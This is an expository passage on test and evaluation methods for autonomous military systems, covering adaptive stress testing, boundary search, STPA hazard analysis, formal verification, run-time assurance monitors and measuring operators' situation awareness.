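Other researchers have changed the algorithm and the scoring. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and found them more efficiently, than the tree search Lee and colleagues had used. The original scoring treats all failures as equally bad. This suits a weapon poorly, because damaging a buoy would count the same as sinking a ferry. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) rewards severity as well as likelihood. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses experts' knowledge of which situations are critical.

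### Why a search does not give a failure rate

In the two-aircraft experiment, Lee and colleagues chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then made thousands of attempts to cause a near collision, so the 18 per cent is not the failure rate of ACAS X. A later version had a near collision in about 0.017 per cent of a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters. The 3/*n* formula doesn't apply when a search finds nothing, because the runs are not random draws from the conditions of use. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the algorithm had failed to find one.

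Importance sampling can recover the real failure rate from simulations that include dangerous conditions more often than real missions do. Testers give those runs less weight to compensate. If fog covers 1 per cent of real missions but 50 per cent of simulated ones, each failure in fog counts as 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth, of a failure. A hundred such failures in 1,000 runs then imply a real failure rate from fog of 0.2 per cent. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about two in 1,000 runs, too few for a good estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues used an adaptive form of the method on a complete self-driving system in simulation.

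The result depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. If fog actually occurs in 10 per cent of missions, the failure rate in the example is 2 per cent, ten times the estimate. Traffic and weather records can supply such frequencies for a car, but there are no records of how often a future enemy will use a particular decoy.

Adaptive stress testing has a related weakness, because it ranks failures by how probable their causes are, but an enemy can create improbable causes on purpose. Testers could remove the scoring penalty for unlikely enemy actions while keeping it for unlikely weather. The search would then look for the worst an enemy could do in ordinary conditions, though only using tactics included in the simulator.

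### Searching for the edge

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military, developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*. RAPT searches for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result, rather than for failures. For instance, moving an obstacle by a few metres might turn a successful mission into a failed one.

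RAPT uses a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the slow simulator. Testers first define which features of the scenario may vary, and the tool simulates some examples. It then fits a Gaussian process, a type of surrogate that predicts a score for every untried scenario and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. For each candidate scenario, RAPT combines the uncertainty with the slope, meaning how steeply the predicted score changes nearby. It simulates the candidates with high combined values, refits the surrogate and repeats the process. Using the slope directs the runs towards boundaries, and including the uncertainty prevents them from all clustering at the first boundary found.

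The saving is easiest to see with a single factor. If a patrol drone ignores a fishing boat 1,000 metres away and turns towards one at 200 metres, the boundary lies between those distances. A run at 600 metres halves the gap, and eight runs chosen this way locate the boundary to within about three metres. It would take about 250 evenly spaced runs to do as well. RAPT has to do something similar with many factors at once, so the boundary is a surface instead of a point. Efficiency matters because a simulated mission can last several hours and some autonomy software can't run faster than real time.

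Mullins and colleagues first tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew, then on a simulated undersea vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a waypoint across a two-kilometre area and then travel to a recovery point before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, could lie anywhere in the area, so the search varied six numbers, two coordinates for each obstacle. The vehicle headed home as soon as it estimated that its battery would run out before it finished the remaining route. Its sonar reached only 1,000 metres ahead, within a 60-degree arc, so the vehicle might detect too late that an obstacle blocked the short way back.

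Each run received two scores, one for completing the mission by reaching the waypoint and one for getting home. A vehicle can turn back early and get home safely without reaching the waypoint, or reach it and be lost when the power runs out on the way back. Both can happen when the sonar, navigation and battery all work properly. *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation* (2017) describes such failures as a particular risk when a system must choose between mutually exclusive objectives.

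After the search, RAPT groups runs with similar results and looks for boundaries, where neighbouring scenarios fall into different groups. Test planners can repeat these scenarios on a live range, where they can run only a few trials. A trial deep inside a safe region would probably just confirm what everyone expects. A person still has to decide which boundaries matter, because many are harmless. For example, designers want a vehicle to turn back when its battery falls to a certain level.

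Small, isolated regions of failure are harder to find. If a failure occurs only when each of six numbers lies within a particular twentieth of its range, it occupies one part in 64 million of the space. The surrogate estimates results between runs from the runs already made, so it cannot guide the search towards that region without a run in or near it. Adaptive stress testing can have the same difficulty if the miss distance does not shrink as the search approaches a failure.

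### Newer work, and the problem of swarms

RAPT dates from 2017, but the Department of Defense still listed it as a resource for boundary testing in September 2025. Much of the research since 2017 has concerned self-driving cars. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) develops the surrogate approach for agents that make decisions. *SCOUT* (2025) offers a lightweight way to assess how well a set of driving scenarios covers the possible situations, and *SafePlanner* (2026) tests the part of a driving system that plans the car's movements. Few drivers want a self-driving car to fail, so adapting such work to weapons would require models of opponents who want the system to fail.

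Swarms make every search larger. If one of four things can happen to a drone at each step, a swarm of twenty has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible joint disturbances per step. A surrogate that takes each drone's position and speed as separate inputs would also need far more runs than one with six inputs. The 2025 guidebook suggests dividing up the space, using statistics to reduce the number of variables, or taking more samples.

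Testers could simplify the problem by describing the swarm as a whole, for example by its spacing and the average number of neighbours each drone has. That would suit the fishing-boat chase, which spreads once each false turn sets off more than one further turn on average. A boundary search that varied the number of neighbours might find this threshold in a modest number of runs. But testers using averages would miss a failure that depended on one drone being in a particular place. Some interactions need only one more participant than the usual test includes, as in the three-aircraft result from ACAS X, so a less demanding precaution would be to search groups of three, four and five thoroughly before attempting the full swarm.

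### What the simulator leaves out

An automated search can find only behaviour that its simulator can produce. In the ACAS X experiments, the sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. The search could choose how pilots flew when they had no instruction to climb or descend, but it could not make them misunderstand one. It therefore could not reproduce a mistake like the one made by the Patriot tactical director in 2003, who did not realise what his order would do.

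Omissions from a simulator can also produce failures that are unlikely in reality. Real collision-avoidance systems warn pilots about nearby traffic before telling them to manoeuvre. The simulator left out the effect of these warnings, and Lee and colleagues concluded that some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced were even rarer than their model predicted. Fixing such unlikely failures can do harm. If ACAS X intervened earlier to prevent these manoeuvres, it would also issue more unnecessary alerts, which crews may learn to ignore.

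The definition of failure also limits what the search can find. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near misses as examples of what testers might count as failure for a car. For the patrol drones, they might define it as firing at a target that no drone had selected. The search would then not flag a run in which all twenty chased a fishing boat without firing, because that run would count as a success.

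Unintended engagements are also harder to measure than collisions. Two aircraft are always some number of feet apart, but there is no obvious distance between identifying a fishing boat correctly and attacking it. Testers might use the weapon's confidence that a vessel is hostile. If it attacks at 90 per cent and rates the fishing boat at 30 per cent, the miss distance is 60 percentage points. This works only if the confidence rises gradually. If it jumps from 30 to 95 per cent when the light changes, the scores before the jump don't show that the search is close to finding an error.

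Testers can also look for unusual behaviour without defining failure in advance. RAPT partly does this by grouping similar results. In one version of the undersea experiment, Mullins and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail scores with how close the vehicle came to each destination and how much energy it had left at that point, to see whether this would reveal kinds of behaviour that the simpler scores hid. Statistical tests for outliers can also pick out unusual runs. If the drones normally stay about 3,000 metres from civilian vessels, with a standard deviation of 500, a run in which they come within 300 metres is 5.4 standard deviations below the average. An analyst would probably investigate that run even if no drone fired.

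This only partly answers the objection about criteria. Someone still has to record the distance to civilian vessels, or the chase will look normal. Frequent bad behaviour does not stand out either. If drones chase boats in 40 per cent of runs, chasing is part of the usual pattern. Ordinary runs can also trigger false alarms. With normally distributed data, a threshold of three standard deviations flags about 27 ordinary runs in every 10,000. If testers apply it to 20 independent measurements, they will have about 540 flags to examine, and a tired analyst may dismiss one that marks a real problem.

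Testers can also check the simulator against live trials. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends alternating between many simulated tests, for breadth, and a few realistic ones that repeat identical scenarios to see whether the results agree. It also recommends running the weapon's actual software inside the simulation where practical, so that testers do not have to rely on an imitation of it. Live trials are especially useful near the point where the simulator predicts that the weapon's behaviour will change. If the simulated drone turns towards boats closer than 600 metres and the real one does so at 700, a trial at 650 metres will expose the error, but trials at 200 and 1,000 metres will not.

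The guidebook recommends that testers compare variability as well as averages, and for rare failures the variability can matter more. Suppose a simulated ground vehicle stops in 40 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If stopping distances follow a normal distribution, it will exceed a safety limit of 50 metres about once in 3.5 million stops. A real vehicle with the same average but a standard deviation of 8 metres would exceed the limit about once in ten stops, and comparing only the averages would not reveal the difference.

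Ten live stops would show that something was wrong but would not measure the problem precisely. With an observed standard deviation of 8 metres, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 5.5 to 14.6 metres, which puts the chance of stopping beyond the limit between about 3 and 25 per cent. More live trials would narrow this range, but their cost is why the testers turned to a simulator.

Live tests are most convincing when they check a failure that a simulation search has already found. Engineers can reproduce that failure on a range, or show that it came from a flaw in the simulator, without knowing how often it would occur in war. Confirming that a simulator has left nothing out is much harder. A range can't stage dozens of Patriot radars among thousands of friendly flights, so a simulator's accuracy in the conditions of the 2003 Iraq war would have depended largely on whether its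 designers had thought of radar interference.

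## Hazard analysis, formal proof and instrumented live trials

An automated search can't go beyond its simulator, so testers also need to work out from a weapon's design which situations could be dangerous, including those in which nothing breaks. They can do this on paper with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed since 2004. *STPA Handbook* bases the method on a model of accidents in which component failure is only one possible cause.

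STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands, receives feedback about their effects, and chooses the next command based on what the person believes, or the software has recorded, about what is happening. If the feedback is late, missing or misleading, a controller can give a dangerous command even when every component works properly.

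### Four steps on an airfield gun

In autonomous mode, the airfield gun described earlier uses a computer to identify targets from radar data and fire on them. One operator watches a screen and can press a "hold fire" button, and the control tower telephones him about friendly flights.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are deaths among friendly forces or civilians and damage to the airfield. One hazard is that the gun fires while a friendly aircraft is in its line of fire. Another is that an attacking drone gets close without being engaged.

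They then draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the parts of the system. The operator commands the computer, which commands the gun. The radar reports to the computer, the computer reports to the operator through the screen, and the tower reports only to the operator. The diagram already shows that the computer receives the tower's information only if the operator enters it.

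In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 paper, points out that a command is unsafe only in a particular context. For example, firing is correct when a hostile drone is attacking but disastrous when a friendly one is landing. The analysts therefore check each command for four ways it could cause a hazard.

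| How the command causes a hazard | Computer: "fire" | Operator: "hold fire" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A hostile drone attacks and the gun stays silent | The gun is about to fire at a friendly drone |
| The controller gives it | A friendly drone is in the line of fire | A hostile drone is attacking |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The computer fires before it has finished identifying the target | The operator presses the button after the burst has left the barrel |
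| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The burst continues as the barrel swings past a parked aircraft | The operator releases the button before the friendly drone has landed |

Analysts can turn each entry into a requirement. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives templates such as "Controller X shall not provide CMD Y when E". For this gun, one requirement would be "The computer shall not fire when a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire".

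In the fourth step, the analysts ask how each unsafe action could happen. Their scenarios cover why a controller might give a bad command and why a good command might have no effect, for example because a damaged cable stops the "hold fire" signal from reaching the gun.

One scenario for the gun involves no damage. The tower telephones to say that a friendly drone is approaching, and the operator tags it as friendly on the screen, which stops the gun from firing at that track. The drone passes behind a hangar for four seconds. The computer deletes the track and opens a new one without a tag when the drone reappears. The display keeps moving the old friendly icon along its last course for ten seconds, to stop icons from flickering during short gaps in radar coverage, and this icon covers the new one.

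The computer's records now show an unidentified drone at close range, and its rules require it to fire. The operator sees a friendly icon, believes the tag is blocking the gun, and so has no reason to press the button. Both decisions would be right if the computer's records and the operator's belief were correct.

The analysts might require the computer to wait for the operator whenever a new track appears close to where a friendly one vanished. But an enemy drone could then gain several seconds by following a friendly one in, so they would have to check whether the new rule makes the gun more likely to hold fire when it should shoot. They have also found an inexpensive trial. They can disconnect the firing circuit, fly a tagged drone behind the hangar and watch what the operator does.

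*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives an example of a similar disagreement, in which a drone is landing with little fuel. The flight software estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude and aborts the landing because the estimate is too high. The remote operator has a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable and expects the drone to land, so he does not send the command that would force it to. The software's feedback to him does not include crosswind. If he asks for another landing, the software will abort again.

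### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) before a July 2023 flight in which neural networks trained by reinforcement learning flew the XQ-58A, a large drone. The team treated the networks as a black box that might do anything at any time, and asked whether the surrounding safety arrangements would keep the flight safe if they did. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. According to the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook, STPA uncovered another 50 safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend using the method during design, because by the time of the test the team could only patch some of the problems through procedures.

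Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, is one of the established alternatives. Analysts work backwards from an accident through combinations of events, joined by "and" and "or", until they reach basic events such as a broken sensor. Given a probability for each basic event, they can calculate the probability of the accident.

Suppose the airfield computer loses a friendly tag on one return flight in 100, and operators fail to stop one wrong engagement in 50. If the two events are independent, a fault tree gives one shootdown in 5,000 return flights. In the hangar scenario, however, the old icon covers the untagged track and keeps the operator from intervening. The true rate could then be close to one in 100, fifty times higher. A fault tree can include the icon's effect, but only if the analyst anticipates it.

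In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas credits fault trees with reducing accidents caused by component failures but argues that they overlook flawed requirements, software errors and harmful interactions. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), however, produces no probabilities, so a team that has 50 scenarios and can afford to fix only ten needs another way to rank them. According to the guidebook, the quality of the results can also vary widely with the analysts' skill and with which experts take part.

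Only one of the published comparisons here is a controlled experiment, and it is small. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students used STPA, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (which works upwards from the ways each component can fail) to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took beginners longer, and the students found the methods about equally easy to use. The experiment counted requirements, so it can't show whether the extra ones would have prevented accidents.

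Specialists from NASA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the American, European and Brazilian aviation regulators tried STPA on real systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report that the participants found real flaws the earlier teams had missed. The organisers compared the findings with problems that had appeared in service, which they had withheld from the participants until then. The trial is better evidence than the student experiment, but Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and many of the conclusions rest on participants' opinions.

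Another weakness of both the regulators' exercise and the XQ-58A analysis is that STPA followed an earlier analysis, and a fresh team might have found something new with any method. A fairer comparison would have one new team use STPA and another use fault trees. Even so, the hazards STPA is said to add are the kind that matter most for autonomous weapons, because they come from software and people interacting without any component failing.

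### Teams of people and machines

Standard STPA examines one command at a time, so it can miss hazards that arise between controllers sharing a task. For instance, two guns may each leave a drone to the other, although either decision alone would have been safe. An extension called STPA-Teaming therefore looks for unsafe combinations of commands. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* starts from what human teams do, such as establishing roles, transferring authority and helping one another.

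Researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to a five-day course for operators of reconnaissance drones. The operators controlled up to three drones at a time and alternated between directing the mission and looking after the vehicles. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order or a suggestion. Alerts occasionally overwhelmed them, and they were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue its task.

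The researchers had already observed many of these difficulties during the course, so the case shows that STPA-Coordination can organise known problems and turn them into design changes. It is weaker evidence that the method can predict such problems. The detailed analysis also covered only one session, in February 2024.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) describe a different method in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*. Analysts draw the decision cycles of the person and the machine side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, and ask what could go wrong there. For example, the machine's output might be wrong, or might change sharply after a small change in its input. In an invented air-traffic example, a computer keeps revising its recommended landing order faster than the controller can understand it. The controller may start to ignore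 the computer or may follow it without understanding, and the two responses need different remedies. The method is still a proposal, but analysts can apply it before anyone has built an interface.

### What a formal proof covers

Hazard analysis depends on people thinking of the right scenario, whereas formal verification can check every case that a mathematical model allows. In model checking, a program visits every state that a finite model can reach and reports any that breaks a stated property. In theorem proving, engineers use software to construct a proof step by step, which takes more expertise but can handle more complex designs. Static analysis checks code, without running it, for certain faults, such as two processes that each wait for the other.

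The airfield gun's mode logic is small enough to check completely. Suppose the model records whether the gun is in permission mode or automatic mode, whether the operator has given permission, whether the hold is on, and whether the gun is idle, tracking or firing. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, or 24, combinations. An obvious safety property is:

always (firing → automatic or permitted)

The property is that whenever the gun is firing, it is in automatic mode or has permission. The model checker tries every possible sequence of events and finds no violation. But the accident described at the beginning can still happen, because the gun restarts in automatic mode after a power cut, and the property allows it to fire in that mode.

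The engineers might then add a record of whether the operator has selected automatic mode since the gun last started, which doubles the number of combinations to 48, and check another property:

always (automatic → selected)

This time the checker returns a counterexample in which the power fails while the gun is in permission mode, and the gun restarts in automatic mode without anyone having selected it. Changing the default mode fixes the fault, and the checker can confirm that no other sequence produces it. Testers might have needed many trials before one included a power cut at the right moment.

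The proof still doesn't cover whether an operator who chose automatic mode an hour ago remembers doing so. It also assumes, for instance, that the "hold fire" signal always arrives and that the objects the radar reports are real. If interference makes the radar report a missile that isn't there, as apparently happened with Patriot in 2003, the gun can satisfy both properties and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. Software can check some of these assumptions during operation, a technique known as run-time verification, but it can't check whether an operator has understood the screen.

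The size of the model is another limit. Twenty drones with 48 states each have more than 10³³ joint states, before the model includes their positions. Engineers can simplify the model by grouping similar states, or prove a property for only one drone and its neighbours, but they then have to show that the simplification has not removed the interaction they are looking for.

The best-known military application of formal proof protects a vehicle's software from intruders. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme put formally verified software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's uncrewed Little Bird helicopter. The helicopter used seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it keeps programs separate. In 2015, professional hackers who started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system failed to break into its flight controls. The proof covered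 the separation between programs and did not show that the flight software would choose a sensible route.

Learned components are harder to verify formally because a proof requires a precise statement of the property. Nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a fishing boat, so nobody can prove that a classifier recognises them all. The task is easier when the inputs are a few physical quantities. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked neural networks for a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system designed for uncrewed aircraft. Each network had only 300 internal units and took inputs such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved some properties and found inputs that violated others. A modern image classifier may have millions of units, and its inputs are pixels.

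### A right action for a wrong reason

Cognitive instrumentation records what a system perceived, what it inferred and why it chose its action. Suppose an armed patrol drone meets a civilian boat in each of 50 trials and never fires. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of wrong engagements is about 6 per cent. Suppose the recordings also show that in 15 of the trials the drone classified the boat as hostile and held fire only because another drone was in the way. It then misidentified the boat in 30 per cent of trials, an error rate that testers could not have found by counting shots.

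*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) proposes recording the system's world model, the stored information it uses for later decisions. Testers compare the model with what was really there. If the model is wrong, the fault is probably in perception. If the model is right but the system draws a false conclusion from it, the fault is in the reasoning. If the conclusion is also right, the fault is in how the system selects actions.

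A world model can also be accurate but incomplete. For example, a vehicle that measures how well its wheels grip but not the temperature may brake badly on ice, even though its measurements are correct. Improving its algorithms won't help much if it needs another sensor.

Sparrow and colleagues use the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 to illustrate the problem. When they wrote, the investigation was incomplete, and the car might have mistaken her for a harmless object, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left the response to the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's recorded data to settle much of this in 2019. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, each time discarding the history it needed to predict her path. Without the recordings, investigators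 would have known little more than that the car had failed to stop.

Testers need records of both the people and the machines in a team. Sparrow and colleagues describe cases where either of two plans would work, but the person follows one and the machine follows the other. If two drones attack the airfield, for instance, the operator might aim a second gun at the nearer drone, expecting the automatic gun to engage the farther one. If the automatic gun also engages the nearer drone, the farther one gets through. A log of the automatic gun alone would show only a reasonable choice of target.

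Testers can learn less from the records of an instrumented trial when the system uses a neural network. They can store every number inside the network without knowing what any of them represents. A network that converts camera images directly into steering commands may have no separate stages of perception and reasoning for them to compare. Some methods estimate which parts of an input influenced a decision, but those that Sparrow and colleagues discuss work only in some cases and need detailed access to the network's internal numbers.

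Even a readable log can leave the cause of an error uncertain. If a classifier misses cougars because its training pictures of cats showed only house cats and tigers, the log shows the wrong label but not whether the algorithm or the data produced it. Recording equipment also adds weight to a small drone and uses space and power. The guidebook warns that the volume of data may overwhelm analysts, and in September 2025 it still described resources for cognitive instrumentation as lacking.

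### From model aircraft to full trials

Test teams can try out a weapon's software on a cheaper vehicle, called a surrogate platform, before risking the real one. The Department of Defense describes a progression for aircraft in which the software flies a simulated aircraft, then a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then a fighter surrogate such as the X-62A (a modified F-16), and finally the aircraft it is meant for. Teams can also try the software on a foam hobby aeroplane. If the interfaces are the same at each stage, engineers can move the software from one stage to the next without rewriting it.

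A surrogate can reveal bad decisions but may hide faults that depend on the real vehicle. If a small surrogate drone can reverse its turn in one second and the real vehicle needs three, software that waits until the last moment to avoid a neighbour may pass every stage of testing except the final one, which uses the real vehicle. Testers can reduce this risk by making the surrogate respond more slowly or adding delays to its controls.

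Live, virtual and constructive testing mixes real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. One real patrol drone could fly over empty sea while its software receives the positions of nineteen simulated neighbours and a simulated fishing boat. If the group starts to chase the boat, only one real aircraft turns, and nobody is at risk. The team can then replace the simulated drones with real ones a few at a time. The guidebook recommends a similar progression, starting with mostly simulated elements and adding people and real equipment as the system matures.

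The link between the real and simulated parts can create emergent behaviour or hide it. Suppose position reports reach the real drone 0.2 seconds late. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 25 metres per second, get 10 metres closer in that time, a fifth of the 50-metre spacing they are meant to keep. The real drone may then swerve late and set off a chase that would not happen outside the test. Simulated neighbours also don't jam its radio or disturb the air around it unless someone has modelled those effects.

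Full trials with real vehicles, people and opponents include the effects that nobody modelled. They are also the most dangerous kind of test, because testers are trying to provoke unexpected behaviour from a machine that can hurt them.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets testers take more risks, because a simple, trusted monitor can override the weapon's main controller before the weapon breaks a safety limit. The monitor checks the weapon's position, speed and condition, and if a limit is too close, it switches to a backup such as turning away, levelling off or shutting down. It can do this without any information about how the controller works. Engineers may also be able to formally verify the monitor even when they can't verify the neural network in the controller.

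The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. Suppose a drone is flying at 30 metres per second straight towards the edge of a test range. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the drone travels 15 metres before it starts to turn. A turn with 45 degrees of bank has a radius of about 92 metres, so the monitor must act at least 107 metres from the edge. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second, it needs about 165 metres. A fixed limit of 107 metres is unsafe in that wind, but a limit of 165 metres would cut off harmless behaviour on a calm day. According to the guidebook, defining such limits is a significant challenge when speed, height, wind and other aircraft all vary.

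Before the XQ-58A flight, the Air Force built several safeguards around the neural networks. The aircraft's computer limited the size of their commands and switched them off if the aircraft went beyond set speeds or altitudes. The networks' own software was also designed to disengage at those limits, and the remote pilot could disable it at any time. After a disengagement, the aircraft automatically levelled itself before control passed to the pilot.

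Bowers and Thomas found gaps in these safeguards. The command limiter checked each command separately, so it could not block a dangerous combination of permitted commands or a series of left and right rolls that grew steadily worse. The team could not easily change the limits for the automatic switch-off, so they could only test it by flying the aircraft to the real limits.

The safeguards also made mode confusion possible. The pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the networks were not always in control in that mode, and the pilot had no direct indication of what they were doing. A pilot could therefore believe that the networks were flying when they were not, or wait for a handover that had already happened.

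A working monitor can also hide the behaviour testers are trying to study. Suppose it intervenes in 30 of 200 flights and none of the flights breaks a limit. Counting accidents would give an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on the accident rate, although the controller came close enough to a limit to trigger the monitor in 15 per cent of flights. Testers can avoid this by counting every intervention as a possible failure of the controller. They can also load the recorded conditions into a simulator and continue the flight with the monitor switched off to see what would have happened.

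Results obtained with a monitor apply to the controller and monitor together. If a manufacturer removes the monitor before fielding to save weight, the armed forces receive a system that nobody has tested. If the monitor stays, operators may see so few errors that they trust the controller too much. A controller that learns while the monitor protects it may also not learn to stay away from the limits, unless its training penalises interventions.

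Monitors are harder to design for weapons than for aircraft. A monitor can enforce rules about geometry, such as not firing towards the control tower, because it can check angles reliably. But it would need its own classifier to identify a hostile boat, and would then no longer be simple. The safe backup is also less obvious. Ceasing fire protects a friendly drone but may let a missile through, and a monitor that stops the airfield gun whenever the radar data look odd would give an enemy a reason to tamper with the data.

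In a group of drones, an intervention can itself set off emergent behaviour. If a monitor turns one patrol drone away from the edge of the range, neighbouring drones may follow, as they followed the first swerve towards the fishing boat. Engineers could have the monitor label the turns it commands so that other drones ignore them. They would then need to test what the group does when the label arrives late or not at all.

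## Testing operators and machine together

A run-time monitor can stop a gun from firing towards the control tower, but it can't reliably tell a friendly drone from a hostile one, so that check usually falls to the operator. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, and that testers generally don't check effectively whether people can do this. Testers also often ignore cases where an operator overrules a machine that was right.

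Testing the software alone can favour the wrong design. Helmer and colleagues compare a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, but whose errors people struggle to correct, with one that is right 90 per cent of the time and works better with its operator. If, for example, operators catch a fifth of the first system's errors and four-fifths of the second's, uncaught errors make up 4 per cent of decisions with the first system and 2 per cent with the second. The less accurate system is then safer, provided its operators don't also overrule many correct decisions.

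### What operators must be able to do

The Pentagon's testing manual, as described earlier, requires testers to evaluate how well operators understand a weapon and respond to it. In practice, the operator of the airfield gun needs four abilities:

- **Predicting its next action.** The gun is tracking a drone. Will it ask for permission or simply fire?
- **Interpreting what it has done.** The gun has stopped tracking. Has it lost the target or classified it as friendly?
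- **Noticing when it leaves its operating envelope.** Heavy rain has cut the radar's range below anything in the specification.
- **Intervening in time.** The operator has to press "hold fire" before the burst leaves the barrel.

An operator may have some of these abilities and lack others. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that an operator must both understand that intervention is necessary and have the control to carry it out. An operator can fail to intervene because the button doesn't work or because they never looked up and saw the danger. These failures have different remedies, so testers need to record which one occurred.

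Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding standards for human oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must identify inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone, which requires the person not to override the machine when it is right. If the gun in a trial sounds an alarm and stops, the trial tests only handover. The operator might pass it easily and still fail to notice when the gun aims at the wrong aircraft without sounding an alarm.

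### Asking operators what is happening

The most direct way to find out what operators understand is to question them during a simulated mission. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends organising the questions around the engineer Mica Endsley's model, which divides situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. For the airfield gun, testers might ask how many aircraft are within five kilometres, which of them the gun has classified as hostile, and what the gun will do in the next ten seconds.

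In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers stop the simulation at random moments, hide the displays and question the operator. They check the answers against the simulator's record. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when the work allows, and testers measure how long a correct answer takes. Green and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found both methods reliable and about equally good at predicting performance.

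An operator who knows where to find the gun's mode on the screen but has not memorised it may do badly in SAGAT once the displays go blank. SPAM lets the operator look, but a busy operator may put off the question until the dangerous moment has passed. Either method can also change what it measures, because an operator who has just answered a question about the firing mode will probably check the mode more often for the rest of the session.

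When testers ask an operator to predict what the gun will do next, they should choose moments at which a correct mental model and a plausible wrong one lead to different predictions. Suppose an operator wrongly believes that the gun always restarts in permission mode. If only two of 20 questions concern a restart, this operator can still score 90 per cent. Testers can also ask how confident the operator is, since someone who is wrong and certain has little reason to check the display.

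Writing good questions takes time. Green and colleagues describe goal-directed task analysis, in which testers interview experienced people about an operator's goals, the decisions the operator must make to meet them and the information the operator needs for each decision. Questions based on these interviews cover what matters for the job, but testers have to repeat much of the work for each new role and system.

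A good mission result is a poor substitute for these questions, because an operator who misunderstands the gun may still do well if nothing unusual happens. In one study that Green and colleagues describe, people monitoring a fully automated system understood the situation less well than people working with partial automation or none. That difference might not show until they had to take over.

### Questionnaires, trust and workload

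Testers still mostly use questionnaires to measure situation awareness in operational tests. Operators can fill them in after a mission without interrupting it, but they have to remember what they knew at the time, and they can't report what they failed to notice. Scores on the popular Situational Awareness Rating Technique predict mission performance only weakly, and a meta-analysis cited by Green and colleagues found that they don't predict how well people answer factual questions about the situation. Critics say the technique largely measures mental workload. Limited evidence suggests that ratings by trained observers do somewhat better, though observers see only what operators do and have to guess what the operators understand.

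Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness. In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues combined seven statements about AI into a trust score from 0 to 1. Cadets averaged 0.61 and a comparison group from the public averaged 0.59, but when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it less than half as often as the public group. General beliefs about AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice in the statistical model.

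The overall score also concealed a disagreement about accuracy, which matters for weapons. Among the public, those who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, but among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. A test team would learn more by asking operators how often the gun being tested misidentifies a drone in rain and comparing their answers with the true rate.

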